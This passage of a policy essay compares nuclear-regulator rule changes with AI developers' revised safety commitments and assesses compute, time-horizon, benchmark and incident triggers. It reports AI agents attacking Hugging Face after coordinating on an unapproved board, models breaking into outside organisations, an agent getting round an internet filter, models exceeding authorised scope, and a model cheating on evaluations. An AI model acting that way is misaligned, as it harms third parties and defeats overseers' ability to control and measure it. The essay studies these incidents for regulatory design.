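The NRC also raised the threshold for recording a problem. Companies must still correct minor violations, but inspectors will document fewer of them as Green findings. At least one member of staff formally objected. The staff had also proposed ending a team inspection of how plants find and fix problems. Crowell reported a staff view that the two changes together would be a major departure from graduated oversight. The commissioners kept the inspection but reduced it to two inspectors every three years.

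### Who wanted the changes

In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to look for ways to make its oversight more efficient. President Trump went further in May 2025, when he ordered the agency in Executive Order 14300 to revise the process to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". Gavrilas sent her proposals to the commissioners thirteen days later. Much of the work predated the order, because staff had been holding public meetings about the Act since 2024.

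The industry also wanted changes. The Nuclear Energy Institute sent recommendations in October 2024, and Gavrilas said nearly all of them matched suggestions from NRC staff. She said the institute's letter helped prompt the wider review of inspections, but did not say it led to the change to White findings.

Industry influence is clearer in what the staff dropped. They had planned to develop better performance indicators and then cut inspections in the areas those indicators covered. After meetings in which the industry said that the NRC already had access to the data it needed, the staff abandoned the wholesale revision of the indicators and went straight to cutting inspections. Crowell called this a missed opportunity.

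Changes to the team inspection of how plants fix problems suggest that political direction mattered too. In 2022 staff asked to hold the inspection every three years instead of every two, and the commissioners refused in March 2023. Three years later, after a new law and a presidential order, and with some new members, the commission approved the same interval and halved the team. The trends that the staff cited covered 25 years and were mostly visible in 2023, though plants may have improved since then.

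### What it means that the matrix is guidance

The NRC keeps the matrix in its inspection manual, which is staff guidance. The agency can change it without the notice and comment that a regulation normally requires, and people living near a plant would have little basis for suing if the agency ignored it.

Because the NRC can change the matrix quickly, it could extend its oversight of recovering plants after Davis-Besse without waiting for Congress, and it could correct a threshold that had no documented basis. But the same flexibility allowed three commissioners to remove a trigger over the objections of two.

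In January, the commissioners decided that staff could make future changes that previously required their approval, as long as staff informed them. Nieh wrote that the commissioners had taken control about ten years earlier, when staff paid less attention to risk, and that it was now time to trust the staff. Morgan Lewis points out that staff may make these changes through internal notes that the agency does not always publish, although a majority of commissioners can still take up a planned change as a policy matter.

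If the NRC wants to treat one plant differently from what the matrix prescribes, its executive director must sign a memorandum, which the agency normally publishes. If staff change the matrix for every plant, the new manual will be public, but the reasons might not be. A company that could not get a deviation might therefore do better to ask the NRC to amend the matrix.

Staff can also use the new power to tighten oversight. The memorandum recording the March vote allows them to readjust inspections if safety declines significantly, and requires an assessment of the combined effect of the changes. Crowell had also asked staff to set out by the end of 2026 what evidence would show that the changes had done harm. The memorandum does not include that request, so the NRC could carry out its assessment without first committing to what would count as evidence of harm.

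### Anthropic's promise to pause

AI developers' if-then commitments are even easier to change, because the company that makes the promise can also rewrite it. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic said it would pause training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly enough to threaten imminent global catastrophe.

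In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that an ordinary competitor could trigger it. The company said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk.

The policy led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025, because the company could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. About a week earlier, however, it had amended the policy so that the required security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The change may have been reasonable, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic made it because it had learned something about security or because it was running out of time to meet the old standard.

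Version 3.0 of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the promise to pause. It describes a new system built on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it would help no one if the company stopped training models while competitors continued. Anthropic also said that tests of dangerous capabilities often gave ambiguous results, that governments had been slow to act, and that no developer could meet the highest security standards alone. Chris Painter of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, worried that without clear thresholds the danger could build gradually and never set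 off an alarm. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

Kaplan's argument has some force, because the public may be worse off if a careful developer stops and a careless one takes its place at the frontier. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and its promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold when stopping would be hard. A pause that depends on having a significant lead applies when pausing is easiest. Since 2023, Anthropic had mainly learned that other developers had not adopted similar limits and governments had not imposed them. That is a reason to want a law, but it does not show that the original trigger was a poor measure of danger.

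Anthropic still pauses some work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had stopped external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. A developer can therefore pause without having promised to, but it then chooses what to stop and when to restart.

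### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI kept its "Critical" threshold and reached it. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, prohibited further development of any model that still posed a Critical risk with safeguards in place. The April 2025 version allows development of a model with Critical capabilities, but requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, roughly, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

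On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reported that the company had paused internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls. The framework appears to have had an effect, since OpenAI acted before it was certain.

The larger pauses arose instead from an attack in July by a group of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company classed Astra as its first Critical model in cyber security on 1 September. It began releasing the model to selected customers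 two days later.

That was less than four weeks after the first warning. The version for general use refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers. Releasing a Critical model did not in itself break the 2025 framework, under which the test is whether the safeguards are sufficient. But OpenAI wrote the framework, graded the model, specified the safeguards and judged them sufficient, and no outside regulator has the power to do any of these things. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company also planned to revise its rules.

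The UK's AI Security Institute switched off OpenAI's cyber filters on an early version of Astra and ran the model in a simulation. The model carried out an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model (The Next Web, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*). Because the filters were off, the result does not show that they fail, but a mistaken judgment about them could do serious harm.

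The decision not to release the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, seems to have rested on judgment rather than a preset threshold. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) said that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests and that OpenAI had dropped a public release planned for October. The 2025 framework's thresholds concern what a model can do, such as finding software flaws, and none specifies how often a model may exceed its instructions. OpenAI may have relied on the framework's general requirement for sufficient safeguards, but someone would still have had to decide what was sufficient.

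OpenAI released a model that had crossed its highest published threshold, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra for a failing that no published threshold covered. The second decision supports the case for discretion, which let the company respond to a danger that its thresholds did not measure. But without a threshold, outsiders cannot tell what result would allow Astra's release, or check whether OpenAI would make the same decision if a competitor were about to overtake it.

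### Telling learning from retreat

Regulators and companies should change a rule when they learn that it was wrong, but they will usually describe any change as a correction. Knowing who asked for a change, what evidence supported it, when it happened, and who reviewed it helps show whether it corrected a mistake.

| Change | Who asked | Main evidence | Timing | Who reviewed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
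| Credit for White findings that licensees identify | NRC staff, after instructions from Congress and the president | About a fifth of White findings might qualify; companies would have more reason to look for faults | Before a clear definition existed | All five commissioners approved |
| White findings no longer add up | The same | No plant affected since 2015 | Before anyone could see the effect of the first change | Three commissioners approved, two did not |
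| Engineering inspections every three years | The NRC's chairman | Other inspections can cover the work | Before the NRC had reviewed the existing programme | Staff will review it after 24 months |
| Anthropic's promise to pause removed | Anthropic | Rivals and governments had not adopted similar limits | As its models approached more demanding thresholds | Anthropic's own board, under its amendment procedure |

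Of the three NRC changes, the credit for licensees looks most like learning. It corrects a known flaw, which was that the old rule gave companies less reason to search for problems, and even the two dissenters supported it. The other two changes look more like retreat, because in both cases the agency could have waited for a better opportunity to gather evidence and chose not to. Anthropic's change was a retreat from its promise, even if the company was right that keeping the promise would have done little good.

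None of the questions settles the matter alone. A regulated company may be right that a rule is useless, and it will often be the first to know. Timing is probably the most informative, because people rewriting a rule just before it binds them know what they stand to gain. A regulator could reduce suspicion of self-interest by delaying any loosening for a year and barring companies already near the trigger from benefiting. It could also publish in advance, as Crowell wanted, what evidence would make it restore the old rule.

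### Where to put the rule

The legal form of a rule determines how many people must agree before it changes.

| Form | Who can change it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company | The company can rewrite it when it becomes expensive |
| Agency guidance | The agency's leaders or staff | Officials can loosen it quickly, sometimes with little publicity |
| Regulation | The agency, normally after public comment and subject to challenge in court | Slow to correct; exposed to pressure on the agency |
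| Statute | The legislature | Very slow to correct; officials can still change whatever it leaves open |
| Contract | The parties to it | The public has no say if the parties agree to change it |

An agency has to explain a regulation in public, but the regulation is only as independent as the agency that issues it. E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* reports that the White House now reviews the NRC's rules, including routine ones, and that one person described the aim as leaving "no daylight" between the White House and the NRC. Agencies can also use regulations to make leniency last, as the OCC and FDIC did with their limits on bank examiners.

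Security drills at US nuclear plants show that a statute can protect one part of a rule while the regulator changes others. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress required mock assaults on each plant at least every three years. In 2026 the NRC could extend the interval between cyber security inspections from two years to three on its own authority, but it could not lengthen the interval between drills because Congress had specified it. It instead reduced the drills to one exercise per inspection. The NRC had more room to decide who would run the drills, and it plans eventually to observe an exercise that the company conducts, without supplying the attackers itself. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) condemned these changes as phasing out an inspection programme that Congress had required.

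A contract could constrain AI developers where no law does. A government buying AI services, or an insurer, could require a developer to keep certain safeguards, and could withdraw its money if the developer failed to keep them. But the parties can renegotiate. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI linked some of Microsoft's rights to whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly human-level ability across most work. In October 2025 the two companies revised the agreement, adding an independent panel to check any such claim and extending Microsoft's rights to later models. The panel made the condition harder to abuse, but the extension made it less important. The companies could make these changes without anyone else's approval.

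California's frontier AI law combines two of these forms. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets the attorney general seek penalties if they break it. A developer can still change its framework, and even withdraw a commitment, without risking penalties if it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days.

Different parts of an AI regulator's escalation schedule could take different legal forms. A statute could require the regulator to have a schedule, set the minimum response to the most serious failures, and say who must approve any loosening. A regulation could define the triggers, and guidance could explain how to test for them. Congress divided the rules for banks in a similar way in 1991. It wrote the mandatory responses into law but let regulators set most of the capital ratios, so they could adjust the ratios but not abolish the responses.

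## Whether AI measurements are good enough to trigger automatic action

Even a rule that is hard to change won't protect people if its trigger measures the wrong thing. Critics of fixed triggers expect metric lock-in to be a serious problem for AI, because the technology changes so fast that a measurement can soon stop tracking the danger. But the NRC had a similar problem with nuclear power, which engineers had studied for decades. Within two years of adopting the Action Matrix, it discovered a trigger that missed the danger.

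### A Green plant with a hole in its reactor lid

In February 2002 FirstEnergy shut down the reactor it ran at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to refuel it and to look for cracks in the nozzles, the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC had asked for the search because another plant had found serious cracks. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, workers were repairing one of the nozzles when it tipped to one side, so they examined the steel around it. Acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel and left a cavity the size of a pineapple. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held the water in, and it had begun to bulge.

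GAO called this the most serious safety issue at a US commercial plant since Three Mile Island. It also found that Davis-Besse had received only Green ratings since the new oversight process began in April 2000. One of the plant's indicators tracked leaking cooling water, so the NRC was measuring roughly the right thing.

| Period or limit | Leakage from unidentified sources, gallons a minute |
|---|---|
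| 1995 to mid-1998 | About 0.06 or less |
| Mid-1998 to mid-1999 | Up to 0.8, mostly from a faulty valve |
| After the valve repair | 0.15 to 0.25 |
| Upper limit of Green | 0.5 |
| Limit in the plant's licence | 1 |

The NRC's task force noted that the indicator would have been White in 1999 if the new process had already existed. That would have led to an inspection, but the inspectors might well have accepted FirstEnergy's good explanation, which was a faulty valve. After the company repaired the valve, the leak was still about three times its old level, but it was well inside Green because the indicator compared it with a fixed limit rather than with the plant's own past levels.

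A stricter limit might not have helped much. Tests had shown that acid from a leaking nozzle could eat away about four inches of steel a year, even when the leak was too small for the plant's instruments to measure directly.

There were many other signs, but no indicator measured them. Workers had to clean acid deposits off the air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, which had seldom been necessary before. Filters on the radiation monitors, which used to last a month, sometimes lasted a day, and they contained fine particles of rust. In 2000 FirstEnergy photographed rust-coloured deposits on the lid.

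The NRC's inspectors knew about most of this but did not realise what it meant. Their managers considered FirstEnergy a good performer and were busy with plants that seemed worse. In late 2001 the agency prepared an order to shut the reactor by 31 December for the nozzle inspection, but then let it run until 16 February. GAO found that the NRC had no guidance for such a decision and had relied on a flawed risk estimate. The estimate was too low, but still exceeded the risk the agency generally accepted.

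Davis-Besse therefore reflects badly on both discretion and fixed triggers. The two failures also made each other worse. The Green reading discouraged people from using the judgment that the matrix still allowed them. Under the new process, inspectors could report only problems of more than minor significance, and because the leak was within its limits, their reports stopped discussing it. One resident inspector believed the clogged filters were outside the scope of his inspections, which the task force considered a misconception.

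### What the NRC changed

The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The agency required companies to examine reactor lids more thoroughly and taught its inspectors about acid corrosion. It also placed Davis-Besse under its special process for troubled plants in shutdown, although the plant did not meet all the written criteria. The task force agreed with this decision. The reactor stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million.

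Fixing the measurements was harder. The task force asked the NRC to consider an indicator to track leaks a company had found but not repaired, and how long each had lasted. This resembles the trigger for unfinished repairs that might have forced a decision about Silicon Valley Bank. GAO wanted the NRC to go further and develop better ways to spot a plant's decline early, but the NRC disagreed. It also rejected GAO's request for guidance on when to shut a plant down.

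### Why regulators chose 10²⁵ and 10²⁶

The most common trigger in AI law is the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations was meant to capture the most advanced models, and that training a model of that size cost tens of millions of euros at the time.

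The higher figure of 10²⁶ comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023 and his successor's administration rescinded. The order used it as a placeholder to determine which models developers had to report to the government until the Commerce Department wrote a fuller definition. California's SB 1047 later borrowed the number. Both thresholds describe how large the leading models were, or soon would be, and no one had found that danger begins at either one.

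Computation is still attractive as a trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) pointed out that test results are available only after a developer has built the model, and evidence of its effects on society only after release. A rule about how to conduct training therefore cannot depend on either. Companies that operate data centres may also be able to check a developer's figure.

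The weakness of compute thresholds is that they use computation as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that definitions built on layers of proxies easily drift from their purpose. It cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once people aim for it. *Recital 111* of the AI Act sets the demanding standard that thresholds should strongly predict a model's capabilities and systemic risk.

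### What the count leaves out

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. Suppose the computation needed for some dangerous ability falls by two thirds each year, and a regulator sets its trigger at 10²⁵ operations because models of that size have just acquired the ability. Two years later, a developer can match them with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, a ninth of the trigger. The regulator would have to lower the threshold every year to keep catching models with this ability, but raise it as the leading models grew if it wanted to cover only those, so a single threshold meant to do both will soon fail at one.

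*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes other gaps. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation, and get similar abilities with much less computation. The developer can also fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation of the original training.

Computation at the time of use has further weakened the link between training computation and ability. Models can now reason at length before they answer, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that requires 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that uses much more computation on each answer. The European threshold of 10²⁵ would cover the first model but not the second, which falls below it by a factor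 of ten. None of the laws and policies that the paper compares imposes a duty based on computation at the time of use.

Developers often teach models to reason in this way through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This training counts towards the total, but according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), it can improve performance a great deal while using very little computation.

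The same paper suggests a rough remedy, which is to add the two kinds of computation together on a logarithmic scale:

score = *a* × log₁₀(training computation) + *b* × log₁₀(computation at the time of use)

If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5, cutting training from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ operations lowers the score by 2. Using 10,000 times as much computation for each answer raises it by 2, so the two models get the same score. But customers can increase the computation per answer after release, so a model that was below the trigger when it went on sale could be above it a month later without further training.

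Bommasani and colleagues concluded that regulators should not rely on training computation alone, and that it may work best as a first filter because it is easy to apply. This seems right, because even a quite inaccurate measure can help regulators choose which developers to look at, but it is not a strong enough basis for deciding whether a developer must stop work.

### A matrix based on time horizons

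A regulator could try to measure a model's ability directly. METR, which tests AI models, publishes a "50% time horizon" for leading models. This is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A regulator could use this number to build its own version of the Action Matrix.

| Column | Time horizon | Response |
|---|---|---|
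| 1 | Under 4 hours | Routine reports |
| 2 | 4 to 16 hours | The regulator reviews the developer's safeguards |
| 3 | 16 to 80 hours | An outside audit before release |
| 4 | Over 80 hours | No release without the regulator's approval |

METR's published estimates would place four recent models as follows.

| Model | Estimate | Column |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 2 |
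| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55 | 2 or 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours | 2, 3 or 4 |

The first two are easy, but Mythos Preview sits on a boundary, and its uncertainty range covers much of the columns on either side. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Columns 3 and 4, which contain the most important responses, therefore begin where the estimates become unreliable.

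GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case because it sometimes cheated on the tests. The model's horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counts it as success. A third method gives 71 hours. The choice of scoring method would determine whether the developer faced a review, an audit or a ban on release without approval. There are reasonable arguments for each method, since cheating does not show whether the model can do the task. A regulator may also find the cheating more worrying than the score.

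Corrections to the measurement would also be a problem, because they could move a model to a different column when neither the model nor its safeguards had changed. In March 2026 METR fixed a problem in its method, which lowered some recent estimates by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent cut would lower a model's estimate from 4.5 hours to 3.6 and move it from Column 2 to Column 1.

The columns would also become outdated quickly. Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that time horizons were doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, the leading model's time horizon would go from 4 hours to 16 in eight months, and from 16 to 80 in a little over nine more. Within a year and a half of entering Column 2, the best models would all be in Column 4, where the schedule would treat them alike. Like the other capability triggers proposed for AI, the schedule also takes no account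 of how careful a developer is.

Even the lowest estimates for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol are well above 4 hours, so a regulator could still confidently require a review of both models. The measurement is good enough to trigger this first step of the schedule, but using it to trigger the last step would be reckless.

### When the test set-up changes the answer

A model's score also depends on the software around it, called a harness, which controls things like what the model can remember from earlier in a task. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent, on the same day, with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. A rule that triggered action at 80 percent would have taken effect only with the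 second harness.

A regulator that wants to compare developers needs to test every model with the same harness, and ARC Prize treats the lower score as the like-for-like figure. Judging how dangerous a model is requires the best harness a determined user could build, because criminals will not limit themselves to the standard one. Even that result is only a minimum estimate of the danger, since somebody may build a better harness after the model's release.

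These puzzles do not measure danger, and the tests that come closer to doing so have their own problems. Anterola and colleagues found some in Anthropic's trials of how much its models help experts with biological tasks. Claude Opus 4 improved the experts' scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set beforehand. Testers then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The samples were small and the results came without margins of error, so both the near miss and the decline may be noise. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and do worse than it could.

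Measurement noise matters a great deal when a model's true effect is near the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a factor of 2, the model's true effect is 2.2, and the trial's standard error is 0.3. A single trial has about a 25 percent chance of giving a result below 2 and missing the model. If the regulator runs two independent trials and acts when either result is above 2, that chance falls to about 6 percent. But the second trial also increases false alarms. A model with a true effect of 1.7 would set off the trigger about 29 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for a single trial.

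Thresholds defined in words can fail as triggers, just as numerical ones can. Anthropic's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons refers to "significant help" with novel weapons. In April 2026, the company acknowledged that many existing models already provided such help on a literal reading. It declined to apply that reading and said it would probably rewrite the threshold. As with Anthropic's earlier policy changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is fixing poor wording or weakening its commitment.

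### Would an incident trigger have fired?

A regulator could respond to incidents that have already happened instead of trying to predict danger. For example, a rule could require it to open an investigation and restrict similar tests whenever a developer's model gained "unauthorised access to an outside system". The events of 2026 give a rough idea of how this rule would have worked. Most of the dates below are when the public learned of each case, and a regulator with reporting powers might have known earlier.

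| Case | Would the rule have fired? | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July | Yes | 20 July, when OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible |
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests that went back to April | Yes | By 30 July |
| Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident | Probably | By 9 September |
| OpenAI's agents probed US government websites over the summer | Only if attempts count | By 25 September |
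| An OpenAI agent got round an internet filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot | Depends on the meaning of "unauthorised" | By 25 September |
| Meta delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns | No | |
| Google restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon | No | |

The rule would have caught the most serious cases without a test score or an estimate of training computation, which is the main attraction of incident triggers. A model's unauthorized access to a company's computers will probably mean much the same in five years, whereas a 16-hour time horizon may be unremarkable by then. Bommasani and colleagues also note that incident reports can reveal kinds of harm that a regulator had not thought to list.

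The rule's wording still needs to make clear whose authorisation counts and what counts as an attempt at access. The chatbot that OpenAI's agent questioned may have been open to anyone, in which case its owner had authorised the access even though OpenAI had not. Probing a website may be an attempt at access or just a visit. If the rule covered every attempt, it might be triggered constantly once millions of agents are using the internet, and the regulator would have to ignore most of the alarms.

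Delay is the bigger problem. OpenAI identified its own agents a week after the attack ended, and four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. Anthropic's disclosure came at least three months after the earliest of the tests in which its models broke into other organisations. A short reporting deadline would not have helped much if it started only when the developer noticed. Bommasani and colleagues suggest combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, though they caution that compliance has been low even in some compulsory systems. The Hugging Face case is a good reason to accept reports from victims too.

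An earlier incident can sometimes serve as the trigger. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. A rule triggered by communication between isolated agents might have stopped the test before they harmed anyone, if OpenAI was monitoring for such communication.

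Incident triggers work best when small accidents come before large ones, as they did in 2026. Biological weapons may not follow that pattern, because the first incident could itself be catastrophic. An incident, like a fall in a bank's reported capital, may come too late for regulators to prevent most of the damage.

The absence of incidents is also weak evidence of safety. The rule would not have fired for Meta's delay or Google's restricted release, but that is not much evidence that either company's models are safe. Even if a developer monitors 100 test runs perfectly and sees no break-in, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, because a model with that rate has about a 5 percent chance of completing 100 runs without a break-in. A developer that runs fewer tests, or monitors them less closely, will tend to record fewer incidents than a more careful one.

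### The same evidence in an official's hands

Defenders of fixed triggers can reply that officials with discretion would have to use the same unreliable scores. This is largely true, because regulators cannot tell how dangerous a model is without testing it. If a test puts GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon somewhere between 11 and 270 hours, an official has only the same imprecise estimate that a fixed trigger would use.

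One advantage of officials is that they can combine signs that no single trigger covers. The NRC's task force thought that someone could have discovered the corrosion at Davis-Besse by putting together three facts: an unexplained leak, rust from an unknown source, and deposits on the lid in three successive shutdowns. The resident inspectors knew most or all of this by the spring of 2000, but they did not put it together in the nearly two years that followed.

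A fixed trigger could have prompted a closer look if it had responded to unexplained change. Suppose the NRC had required a specialist investigation whenever a leak stayed above twice its usual level for six months without a known cause. The leak at Davis-Besse would have triggered an investigation within months of the 1999 valve repair. Such a rule is easy to design in hindsight, and it would have sent specialists to some plants with harmless leaks. But nobody would have needed to know in advance that the lid was corroding.

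Poor measurements also make it easier for officials to act on their biases. If a regulator has three defensible scores for the same model, an official who wants to please the developer can choose the lowest, and one who is hostile to it can choose the highest. A schedule that specifies how to count cheating before anyone has tested the model removes that choice. The schedule may specify the wrong method, but the developer cannot lobby for a more favorable one after seeing the results.

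### When a poor trigger is better than none

Whether an inaccurate measurement is good enough to trigger automatic action depends on what the action is. Suppose a regulator tests 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous, and its trigger fires for 3 of the dangerous models and 19 of the harmless ones, so only 3 of the 22 alarms are correct. Without intervention, each dangerous model would cause an expected $1 billion in damage. A review costs $2 million and leads to a repair for half of the dangerous models it examines. A month's halt costs $450 million, as in the earlier example, and is long enough to prevent the damage.

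| Automatic response | Cost of 22 alarms | Expected damage prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Review | $44 million | $1.5 billion |
| One-month halt | $9.9 billion | $3 billion |

The trigger easily justifies a review but falls far short of justifying a halt. A halt would be worthwhile only if each dangerous model threatened more than $3.3 billion of damage. A trigger that fired for only 2 harmless models instead of 19 would lower that threshold to $750 million. A regulator with poor measurements should therefore keep its automatic responses cheap unless the possible harm is very large.

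The calculation compares the trigger with doing nothing. If officials would have reviewed the same three dangerous models anyway, the trigger adds expense without any benefit. Officials seem unlikely to do so at a new regulator with few staff, or at one whose managers regard a developer as a good performer.

But a poor trigger can be worse than none if people take the absence of an alert as evidence of safety. This trigger misses two of the five dangerous models, and the indicator at Davis-Besse missed the corrosion completely. If the regulator cuts back inspections of every developer whose models stay below the threshold, the harm from missing two dangerous models may outweigh the benefit of catching the other three.

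One safeguard is to make favorable results expire. Brundage and colleagues, in their proposal for AI audits, warn that an accurate audit may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want its findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A regulator using automatic triggers could likewise void a passing score as soon as the developer changed the model or gave it a better harness, but keep an alarm in force until somebody had investigated it.
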